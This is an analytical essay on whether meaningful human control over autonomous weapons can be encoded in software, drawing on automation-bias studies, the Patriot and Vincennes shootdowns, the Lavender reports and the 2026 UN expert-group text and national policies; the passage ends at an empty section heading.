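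Some interface designs do help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI, and explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interfaces and found that having the AI ask users questions significantly improved their ability to judge when to rely on it, while text explanations did not.

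A confidence score on the screen is simpler than an explanation, and people can learn to correct for a misleading score. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, with its confidence as the only useful clue. When the AI was overconfident, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern.

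This is encouraging, but the participants learned immediately after each round whether they had been right. An operator may never learn what was in a burning vehicle, and should not need dozens of strikes to find out how far to trust a score. Armies could provide the feedback in simulators. That training would remain valid only while the scores kept the same meaning, and detectors tested at sea gave badly overconfident scores as the waves changed.

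Another option is to teach users where a system fails. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that such lessons helped people anticipate a language model's errors but did not make them more accurate when they worked with the model. For an autonomous weapon, anticipating errors is the more useful skill, because a commander who expects them can leave the weapon off.

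Teaching operators about a system's errors may help less as systems improve. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for types on which a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They found five such types for the older GPT-3.5-turbo, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, but only one for the more capable GPT-4o, which accounted for 11.2%. Sorting the problems differently might have revealed more patterns. But if a capable system's remaining errors are scattered, an instructor can warn operators about only a few of them.

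Military education may affect how people respond to information about a system's testing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Cadets changed it 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and 4.6% of the time when told that testing was still under way. The public's figures were 11.7% and 11.4%.

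Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, though they cannot show that West Point's training caused it. The cadets also knew more about AI, and the two surveys took place three years apart. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it makes the accuracy of the description more important. In the experiment, the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the description did not predict its quality. An officer with the same habit would trust Moyes's engine-seeking weapon more on hearing that it had passed extensive tests, even though they included no lorries.

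### A lock that tests the operator

If understanding is part of human control, perhaps software can enforce it too. A designer could build a weapon that will not activate until the operator completes a checklist and passes a short test. The operator might have to enter the time of the latest photograph of the valley, estimate the civilian traffic and answer questions such as what the weapon does when its link fails.

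Such a lock would keep out people with no training. It could also require a new test after every update, so that nobody used the new version having learned only the old one. After a bad strike, investigators could use the recorded answers to see what the operator had claimed to know. A checklist can also prompt an officer to look for a photograph that would otherwise have stayed in someone's inbox.

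But people can pass a test without understanding the process. Everyone in the experiment by Baer and colleagues had passed a comprehension check on the task's instructions before starting, and many still predicted little better than chance. A test of prediction would be harder to pass without understanding, but some people would still pass with the wrong idea. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of the rankings correctly while holding a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. For instance, when an algorithm ranked posts by likes, people who thought shares and replies also counted could do well, because popular posts tend to have plenty of all three.

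An operator could make the same mistake with a weapon. Someone who thinks it recognises tanks by their guns, when it really responds to hot engines, would correctly predict its behaviour in a test with tanks and parked cars, but wouldn't expect it to respond to a moving lorry.

The test is also limited by what its writers know about the weapon. In Moyes's example, they would have read in the manual that the weapon targets only armoured vehicles, and would mark that answer as correct. An operator who rightly suspected that lorries also match its target profile would get the question wrong, so the lock would be more likely to open for people who believed the manual.

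A better test could show the operator 20 recent images from the valley, ask which objects the weapon would strike, and compare the replies with the weapon software's output on the same images. Nobody would have to decide the right answers in advance. An operator who wrongly expected the weapon to ignore a lorry would find out in time to cancel the mission. The test could still miss rare errors. If the target profile wrongly matches 5% of lorries, 20 images of different lorries would include no false match about 36% of the time. The test also could not show changes that happen after the images are taken, such as the opening of a market.

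Wood and Rebera would give more weight to the person than to the test. They argue that people with good practical judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they also have a minimum of knowledge about how the systems work. They think nobody can write this judgement down as rules, and add that engineers would probably have coded it already if they could. That last argument is weak, since engineers leave many things uncoded because of the cost or because nobody has thought of them. Their main point is stronger. On a misty morning, an officer who has seen sensors fail in fog may keep a weapon locked even though the checklist is complete. But judgement cannot replace missing facts, such as the fact that tractors match the weapon's target profile.

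A software lock also cannot control what people do with their knowledge. A commander may know that lorries match the target profile and still enter "none" for expected traffic because the attack is urgent. A qualified operator may unlock the weapon and hand the controls to a colleague. The tracing condition, which requires somebody to understand the system properly, would then appear to be met in the record, even though the person at the controls understood very little.

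Militaries would also want a way around the lock in emergencies. A ship's crew has no time to answer questions when a missile is ten seconds away, although they could take the test at the start of each watch. A unit on land may come under attack after its only qualified operator has died. The military could record every override and investigate it afterwards, but someone who had not passed the test would still control the weapon during the attack.

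## How people have used automated targeting in practice

US Army crews shot down two allied aircraft with the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The official inquiries record what the crews saw on their screens, how long they had to decide and what they had been trained to trust.

The Patriot air defence system fires missiles at aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one and displays it as a symbol. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the system to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

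Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked with air and missile defence systems for more than 35 years. He reports that engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where the sky is crowded and mistakes are more likely. Early guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The army became so confident in it that it reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

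### A Tornado returning to base

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot system in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew, who had been watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol showing an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and hit the jet, killing both men aboard.

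The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by how they flew and by other traits. Its programmed criteria were very broad because they were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria would presumably have protected the Patriot crew almost as well.

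The software classified the Tornado as a missile partly because the aircraft did not answer a coded radio signal. Coalition aircraft carried equipment called IFF (identification friend or foe) to answer such signals. The Tornado's did not reply, most likely because its power supply had failed, and some failures of that kind produced no warning in the cockpit. The crew that fired also relied on the missing reply, but it was hardly a second piece of evidence, because the software had already counted it.

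The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not how to recognise false alarms.

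The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A programmer could have built in a wait, for instance by requiring a classification to last another 20 seconds before anyone could fire, but a real missile might have killed the crew during that delay.

The American and British findings differ in emphasis. According to the military news story *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, and the aircraft's planned route. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

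### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battalion's fire gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, but the units below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

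Central Command's public account was simpler. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The two batteries' agreement would be weak confirmation if both were running the same software in the same interference, though it may have looked convincing.

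The two shootdowns cast doubt on the view that a human decision before each strike is the essential safeguard. A crew chose to fire at the Tornado. If Hawley is right, nobody chose to fire on 2 April, even though commanders had just added a step to ensure that somebody made that decision. The step failed because an officer gave an order as an instruction to prepare, but the software executed it as an instruction to fire.

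Better code could have prevented this, for example by requiring a separate command to fire after standby. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is deployed. The standby procedure supports that view, since commanders were trying to use it to add a human decision that the software wasn't designed to include.

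An army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight. Crews in both incidents had done what the army trained them to do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the Patriot's task in Iraq differed from the one its designers had in mind. Its operating protocol was largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

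This is a more extreme version of the problem with the supply road and the town. There were about 4,600 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a system that caught every missile would have shot at more friends than enemies if it wrongly engaged more than one flight in 4,600. The actual error rate was much lower, at two flights in 41,000, or about one in 20,000, but those two still made up 18% of the eleven engagements. The comparison is rough, because many flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.

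The panel asked for more operator oversight and control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, and it wanted the encrypted IFF mode repaired. Exercises had already shown that this mode performed poorly, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force first barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission, so the rule in effect stopped the Patriot from doing its job. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's consequences were never tested. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017.

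The army also changed its training. Trainees now face incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But courses had not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, similar incidents still occurred, especially when events did not go as scripted. The general who asked Hawley to investigate had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley doubts that any training can make people reliable at it.

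### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded an aircraft climbing continuously from take-off, inside a civilian air corridor, while transmitting a civilian code, but the crew told their captain that it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them.

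The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes of the flight from the data tapes of the USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. An operator on the ship briefly picked up a military code that the navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The code may have come from another aircraft, because his equipment did not follow the target he had selected. Unless he adjusted the range by hand, it kept receiving signals from near the airport, which military aircraft also used. He announced an F-14, and the crew continued to identify the aircraft as one.

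A petty officer reported that the aircraft was diving, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress perceive what fits the story they already believe. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without looking at his console, and explained that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and had less than a minute to decide once it came within ten miles.

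Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since the aircraft was low enough to attack whether it was climbing or diving. Crowe had at first given the public the crew's version, which might have gone uncorrected without the tapes. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his statement that the plane was diving outside its corridor with the investigation's finding that it was climbing inside it.

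A software rule to hold fire on any aircraft that climbs steadily along an air corridor and sends a civilian code would have saved Flight 655, but the US Navy might not have accepted it. An Iraqi air attack had killed 37 of its sailors the year before. Corridors covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and Crowe noted that an attacker might fly in one, or send a civilian code, as a disguise. Aegis also could not identify types of aircraft, and its designers had left that to people.

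The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time. Crowe recommended examining a way to display "ascending" or "descending" beside each aircraft. He also wanted the vital data in one place, so officers would not have to look back and forth between displays.

### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such incidents are part of a longer trend. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems, operated by at least 60 states, and traced how upgrades since the 1970s had automated more of the work. They found that operators had moved from actively controlling the weapon to supervising it, which left them with little to do most of the time and an almost impossible task when something went wrong.

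Bode and Watts's clearest evidence is about reaction times. Several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to firing at it in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 takes nine or ten seconds but can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at once, which is too many for anyone to deliberate about in that time. Bode and Watts call the resulting control "meaningless" and worry that states have come to treat it as normal without ever debating it.

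The catalogue draws on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and is presented as indicative only. It describes what the systems can do, but armies do not always use the automatic mode, and their rules of engagement are mostly secret.

Bode and Watts's case studies are all disasters, so they cannot show how often supervision works. It is also unclear how much automation contributed to some of them. A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, killing 176. Bode and Watts could not establish which mode either crew was using. They think the Tor-M1 was probably under manual control, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to confuse the two.

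The crews' isolation may explain these cases better than automation does, since a crew working entirely by hand would have lacked the same information. The Buk launcher was apparently operating without its usual command and radar vehicles. The Tor-M1 operator reportedly sought permission to fire but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. The Patriot crew that hit the Tornado had also lost most of its communication links.

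Automation can give operators more information to base their decisions on. One upgrade in the catalogue added an infrared camera to the French Crotale system. The manufacturer says the crew can now see whether a dot on the radar is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. Whether automation reduces human control therefore depends on what engineers automate as well as how much.

Bode and Watts want a treaty to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets, understand the situation around it, and be able to question its output. They do not ask for less automation in general. An operator with six seconds would rarely be able to question the output.

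### Attacks too fast for people

One argument for automation is that people are too slow. In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as certain successes and one as probable, and none of the missiles did any damage or killed anyone on the coalition side. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks that a large salvo of ballistic missiles requires near-autonomous operation, because operators who checked each missile would be overwhelmed.

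Reported success rates are not always reliable. After the 1991 war, official statistics credited the Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report that Bode and Watts cite put the figure below 9%. The evidence for the 2003 count is better because several other sensors observed eight of the interceptions.

Even if the count is right, it only supports automatic fire at ballistic missiles, which move unlike any aircraft. The broad profile that matched the Tornado is still unjustified, since it was used in self-defence, when the crew had a whole minute to act. The F/A-18 is harder to discount because it was shot down in the same mode that stopped the missiles. But that mode did not need to treat an officer's order to get ready as an order to fire. Armies could have removed both faults and kept most of the protection.

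### Experiments on automation bias

Incidents show that trained people sometimes accept a wrong classification, but they don't show how often this happens. Experiments can measure the rate, but they mostly use participants who have never operated a weapon.

In one of the largest experiments on automation bias, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from an algorithm, a human analyst or no one. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If crews follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them rely on the algorithm too much. But the participants were members of the public, with no training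 on the system and nothing at stake.

The 2026 comparison of West Point cadets with the public used a similar task, but cadets are closer to the officers who operate such weapons. The cadets changed more answers when told that their adviser was well tested, but even then they kept more than nine in ten. This is some evidence against the idea that officers accept whatever a machine tells them, but it is weak evidence about a Patriot crew. The cadets had formed their own opinion of the aircraft before they received any advice, whereas the crew first saw the Tornado as a symbol that already meant "missile".

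A changed answer also doesn't necessarily show bias, because the adviser may be right. For a weapon, the important measure is how many false alarms the operator catches. In a hypothetical example, software wrongly flags 20 of every 1,000 friendly aircraft as hostile. An operator who rejects 90% of these false alarms leaves two aircraft in danger, while one who rejects only 5% leaves 19, almost as many as with no operator.

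Practice with feedback seems to help. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, it taught people to correct for an overconfident AI. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little comparable practice, because their training had not covered false alarms. The experiment's participants, however, were not soldiers and did not have to choose between firing on friendly forces and being hit by a missile.

Exercises with real crews are rarer and harder to interpret. UPI (2003) describes one in which Patriot batteries "fired on" friendly jets that had strayed into their zone 50% of the time when jamming blocked IFF and radio. With IFF restored, the rate fell to 6%. This difference is far larger than any effect of describing an adviser as well tested. But the jamming also took away information, so the difference does not measure automation bias. A crew with no bias might still have fired more often. The exercise suggests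 that, for trained crews, a second, independent source of information may matter more than a more sceptical attitude.

### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

In Ukraine, both sides have used small attack drones with automated final guidance. An operator selects a vehicle or position on the video feed, and software then tracks it and steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the operator's link. Kateryna Bondar reported for CSIS in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

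A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person has chosen the particular target and the software only follows it. The operator has looked at the target and can judge whether it is lawful to attack. But if the link fails, nobody can call off the strike when a soldier beside the targeted vehicle raises his hands to surrender, and the software has to keep tracking the right vehicle when two vehicles cross paths.

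Decision-support systems require a person to approve each strike, so they are not autonomous weapons. They still bear on whether human control can be encoded in software, because they test the opposite arrangement. If the person approving a target has too little time or information to reject a bad one, the software's proposal in practice determines what is struck.

The best-known account comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample and finding the system right about 90% of the time. They said the army did not require them to ask why the system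 had marked someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second check could reveal only that the system had marked a woman, not that it had marked a policeman or a man who shared a fighter's name. An error rate of 10% would then remain almost unchanged even though a person had approved every name.

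American forces also used AI tools in the 2026 strikes on Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that the tools sifted data in seconds and shortened work that had taken hours or days. He also said that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but his statement did not specify how long they spent on each target or what they knew about how the software had found it.

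## What international and national rules assign to software and to people

Admiral Cooper's assurance that people will always make the final decision describes American practice. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets. The closest thing to an agreed international text is the report that the UN's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its "set of elements of an instrument" is not binding but could become the basis of a treaty.

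### What the experts agreed

The elements require "control and human judgement" to ensure that the use of lethal autonomous weapons complies with the international law that applies in armed conflict. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them to states the following week, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements specify how people exercise this control and judgement, and add measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly".

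Delegates argued at length about word order. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the group's last week, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. "Human" can describe both nouns in the older phrase but only judgement in the newer one, so control could include steps that no person performs at the time, such as a boundary check.

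The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows that some states wanted the change for this reason. Israel said the older phrase invited people to read it as continuous human control, whereas people might exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom said human mechanisms were only one part of the controls that compliance may require. Portugal had objected that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the same session, recommended attaching "human" to both words.

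The chair's paragraph also had human beings exercising control, so the new wording did not simply give control to machines. Greece preferred the old phrase but accepted the new one for that reason. Much then depends on how governments read the word "indirectly". A government that regards software as a means of human control can describe a boundary check as indirect control by the people who set the boundary. Its opponents can cite the same text to argue that somebody must still be exercising control.

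The group reached consensus partly by leaving things out. France's delegate listed legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on how far a weapon may change its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and the practical side of accountability as missing. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye was still stating for the record, only hours before the adoption, how it interpreted a sub-paragraph on mission parameters, so negotiators may have cut or weakened that limit at the end.

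Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last 15 hours and deleted phrases requiring weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. The report fits Austria's public complaint that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

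Most of these losses concern the machine and how states check it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to keep the requirement of predictability because human control would not be meaningful without it. A commander can hardly judge a weapon's effects in advance if nobody can predict how it will behave. The adopted text still calls for that judgement but seems to do less to ensure that the commander has a reliable basis for it.

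### Sorting the measures

The December draft described measures in enough detail to show which ones software could carry out. The group did not adopt all of them, so the table is not a list of what states agreed to in September.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What code can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, duration and number of strikes | Enforce | A program can check position, time and a counter before each strike, provided its readings are right |
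| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | Enforce, if the rule covers every change | Software can refuse any change that an operator has not authorised, but somebody has to define "significant" |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Enforce the shutdown | A timer needs nobody, but a person may have to notice other reasons to stop |
| Limits on types of target | Support | The limit holds only when the software recognises the target correctly |
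| Testing and realistic simulation | Support | Programs can run thousands of simulated missions, but people choose the conditions and the acceptable error rate |
| Preventing unintended bias, including in data | Support | Software can compare error rates between groups once people have labelled the groups and decided which ones matter |
| Preventing automation bias | Support | A display can show evidence against a match, but the operator has to consider it |
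| Training and instructions | Support | A simulator can provide practice and feedback, but the operator has to learn from it |
| Responsible chain of command | Nothing that replaces people | A program can record who gave an order, but it cannot hold authority or answer for the result |
| Human assessment of legal obligations | Nothing that replaces people | The measure specifies a human, so a program's answer would not satisfy it |
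| Legal review and investigation of incidents | Nothing that replaces institutions | Logs supply evidence, but officials have to interpret it and act on it |

Better technology would change some of these rows but not others. If target recognition became almost perfect, code could enforce limits on target types about as well as it enforces limits on time. A person would still have to make the legal assessment, because the draft requires "assessment of legal obligations by a human" regardless of what the technology can do. However, the draft requires this assessment for the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions, not for each target, so a commander could arguably meet the requirement with one assessment before launch that covers the whole mission.

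The word "significantly" makes the rule on mission parameters harder to encode in software. Suppose a commander authorises a search of one valley, and the weapon extends its boundary by 200 metres to follow a tank. Software can easily block every such extension. It can block only "significant" ones if someone has first decided whether 200 metres is significant, and the answer may depend on whether there is a village just over the ridge. Türkiye wanted it understood that a weapon could still act within parameters a person had already authorised, including to navigate and protect itself. That seems compatible with blocking every extension, since flying around a storm changes the route but not the area in which the weapon may strike. The limit on mission parameters is among those France found missing, which is odd because it is so well suited to software.

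States also weakened the provision on understanding. Under the December draft, they should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects "are understood". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so under the revised text states should ensure only that these things *can* be understood. His summary of the adopted report uses the same wording. An army could meet this weaker requirement with a clear manual that the officer on duty has not read. An unread manual would not provide the functional understanding that Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) treats as a key component of meaningful human control.

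The adopted definition may make it harder for legal reviewers to know what to review. Sari, writing for EJIL: Talk!, gives the example of a military weather station that supplies data to a missile battery which can fire without it. The older drafts would have excluded the station, but Sari thinks the looser wording of the adopted definition might make states review software and sensors merely because they may feed into targeting. That could be useful where the software that combines sensor data has more influence on the choice of target than anything in the missile. It could also leave reviewers with too many peripheral systems to examine.

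### The dispute over "context-appropriate" control

Delegates broadly accepted that a ship's gun and a drone over a town may need different kinds of control, but they disagreed about whether people could exercise all of it beforehand. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had earlier asked them whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether "context-appropriate" control could be indirect and come before then.

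Singapore defended indirect control during the final week. It objected to a proposed clause under which people would keep the ability to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". In its view, the clause implied constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible for air defences that have seconds to react.

But people can keep an ability without using it at every moment. A ship's crew on a six-hour watch can switch a gun to manual when an airliner is due, even if they cannot intervene in the last six seconds of a missile's flight. Singapore's objection is stronger for a drone whose communications link an enemy has jammed, because nobody can then act on a change of mind. The two sides disagree about whether that is a reason to drop the clause or a reason not to send the drone.

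In Canada's view, people first judge the circumstances and then decide how much control an attack needs, whether direct or indirect, and before or during the attack. Canada did not regard the listed measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, because the requirement is to control the weapon's effects in a particular attack. But it insisted that every listed measure applies to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. It pointed out that the wording was already mild, since some measures required only that a user *can* do something. Bangladesh worried that phrases like "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

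A state that followed Canada's reading could send out a weapon with a tight time limit and no means of recall, and argue that the limit made recall unnecessary. That seems reasonable over empty sea, but not on a busy road. Context matters, but the state that wants to use the weapon is also the one describing the context. A minimum list of measures guards against a self-serving description, though it also requires some measures where they add little.

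### "No new legal standard"

Türkiye stated that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. It reads passages that use "must" as restating obligations that each state already has, and it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It also declined to accept that these passages reflect customary law, which can bind states whatever treaties they have joined.

Russia takes a similar view of the law. It told the other states that human control is an important part of complying with the law, but that each state should decide which forms and methods of control to use. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions.

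The ICRC also denies that control over effects is a new standard, but it draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In its view, existing law already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do, so the measures spell out obligations states already have. If an army wanted to activate a weapon on a country road where a tractor might match the target profile, the ICRC would say the law already forbids it. A government that reads the law less strictly could go ahead. Agreeing that there is "no new legal standard" would not settle the argument, because the two disagree about what existing law requires.

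### The American directive

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". This is a requirement for the weapon's design, and it does not require anyone to approve each strike. The US government told the UN group in 2018 that human judgment means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

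The directive sets specific requirements for software and its engineers. The weapon must stay within its limits on time and area, and its interface must be understandable to trained operators, show them the state of the system and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, testers must test it again. The directive assigns other duties to institutions. Lawyers review the weapon, the services write doctrine and train operators, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

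Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects do not need that senior approval. This exemption would cover the Phalanx. It makes sense for missiles, but the Patriot incidents show that the incoming object may not be a missile, even when the weapon is supervised and used for defense.

"Appropriate" is as hard to test as "context-appropriate". An engineer can test whether a stop button works, but not whether a commander had an appropriate level of judgement, unless someone defines that level for the weapon. The retesting rule is firmer, and on this point American policy goes further than the UN text. The American delegation nevertheless told other states that the group needed more time to work out when and how to review modified weapons. Retesting a weapon is not the same as reviewing its legality, but a state that already retests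 weapons should find it easier to add legal reviews.

These requirements come from the 2023 version, which the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update.

### The British account

In 2018 the United Kingdom gave the UN group a paper called *Human Machine Touchpoints*, which describes human control as something exercised throughout a weapon's life. People set national policy, guide research and development, test the weapon, review its legality, train its users, write the rules of engagement, decide on its use and assess the results. At each of these points, people can restrict what the weapon will do or stop the project.

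The American directive also covers many of these stages and differs mainly in emphasis. American policy focuses on whether the finished weapon leaves enough room for a commander's judgement, while the British paper treats the earlier decisions as part of human control in their own right. In 2026 the British delegation still held this view, and warned the group that concentrating on one point in a weapon's life could miss controls that support lawful conduct. It also said that people judge the expected effects and the military advantage, while measures applied to people and machines put that judgement into practice. This distinction between judgement and control fits the adopted phrase.

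The British account describes the Tornado shootdown better than one that looks only at the crew, because control had partly failed years before that night. The crew could not rewrite the software's overly broad criteria in the minute they had.

The account is more useful as a list of stages where people must act than as an argument that enough action early on can replace attention later. None of the people at the earlier stages could know that a market had opened in the valley an hour before the attack. Spreading control over many stages also makes it easier for each official to assume that someone else checked the lorries.

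### Matching control to the weapon and its setting

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, accept in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) that one level of control cannot suit every weapon. But they do not want to leave the choice to each state. They use a scale developed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs roughly as follows:

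1. A person finds and selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

Autonomous weapons occupy the last two levels. The proposal applies the stricter levels by default because it is uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave. A weapon may operate with less control only if states have agreed internationally on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. Under any exception, people must still prevent the weapon from making unlawful attacks when it goes wrong, answer for what it does, and ensure that moral agents take the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

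Software could enforce much of such a scheme once states had written it. Suppose they allowed a ship's gun to fire at incoming missiles under human veto when far from land, but required human approval for each target within 50 kilometres of a coast. The gun's computer could compare its position with a chart and switch modes at the 50-kilometre line. States would still have to decide whether 50 kilometres was the right distance and whether the open sea was empty enough to justify the exception.

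Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme and the phrase "context-appropriate" both adjust human control to the circumstances. If states fail to agree, however, the scheme keeps its strict default level of control in place, while "context-appropriate" leaves each government free to interpret the phrase for itself. This is a strong argument for the default, and presumably also why governments with advanced weapons would resist it.

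The scale measures who has to act, but not how well they can do so. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is accurate, a person approved every name, which looks like level three, but had about 20 seconds and little evidence. Agreed exceptions would need conditions on the time and information the person receives. Otherwise, a program could require approval before every strike and the person could give it by reflex.

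### The November conference

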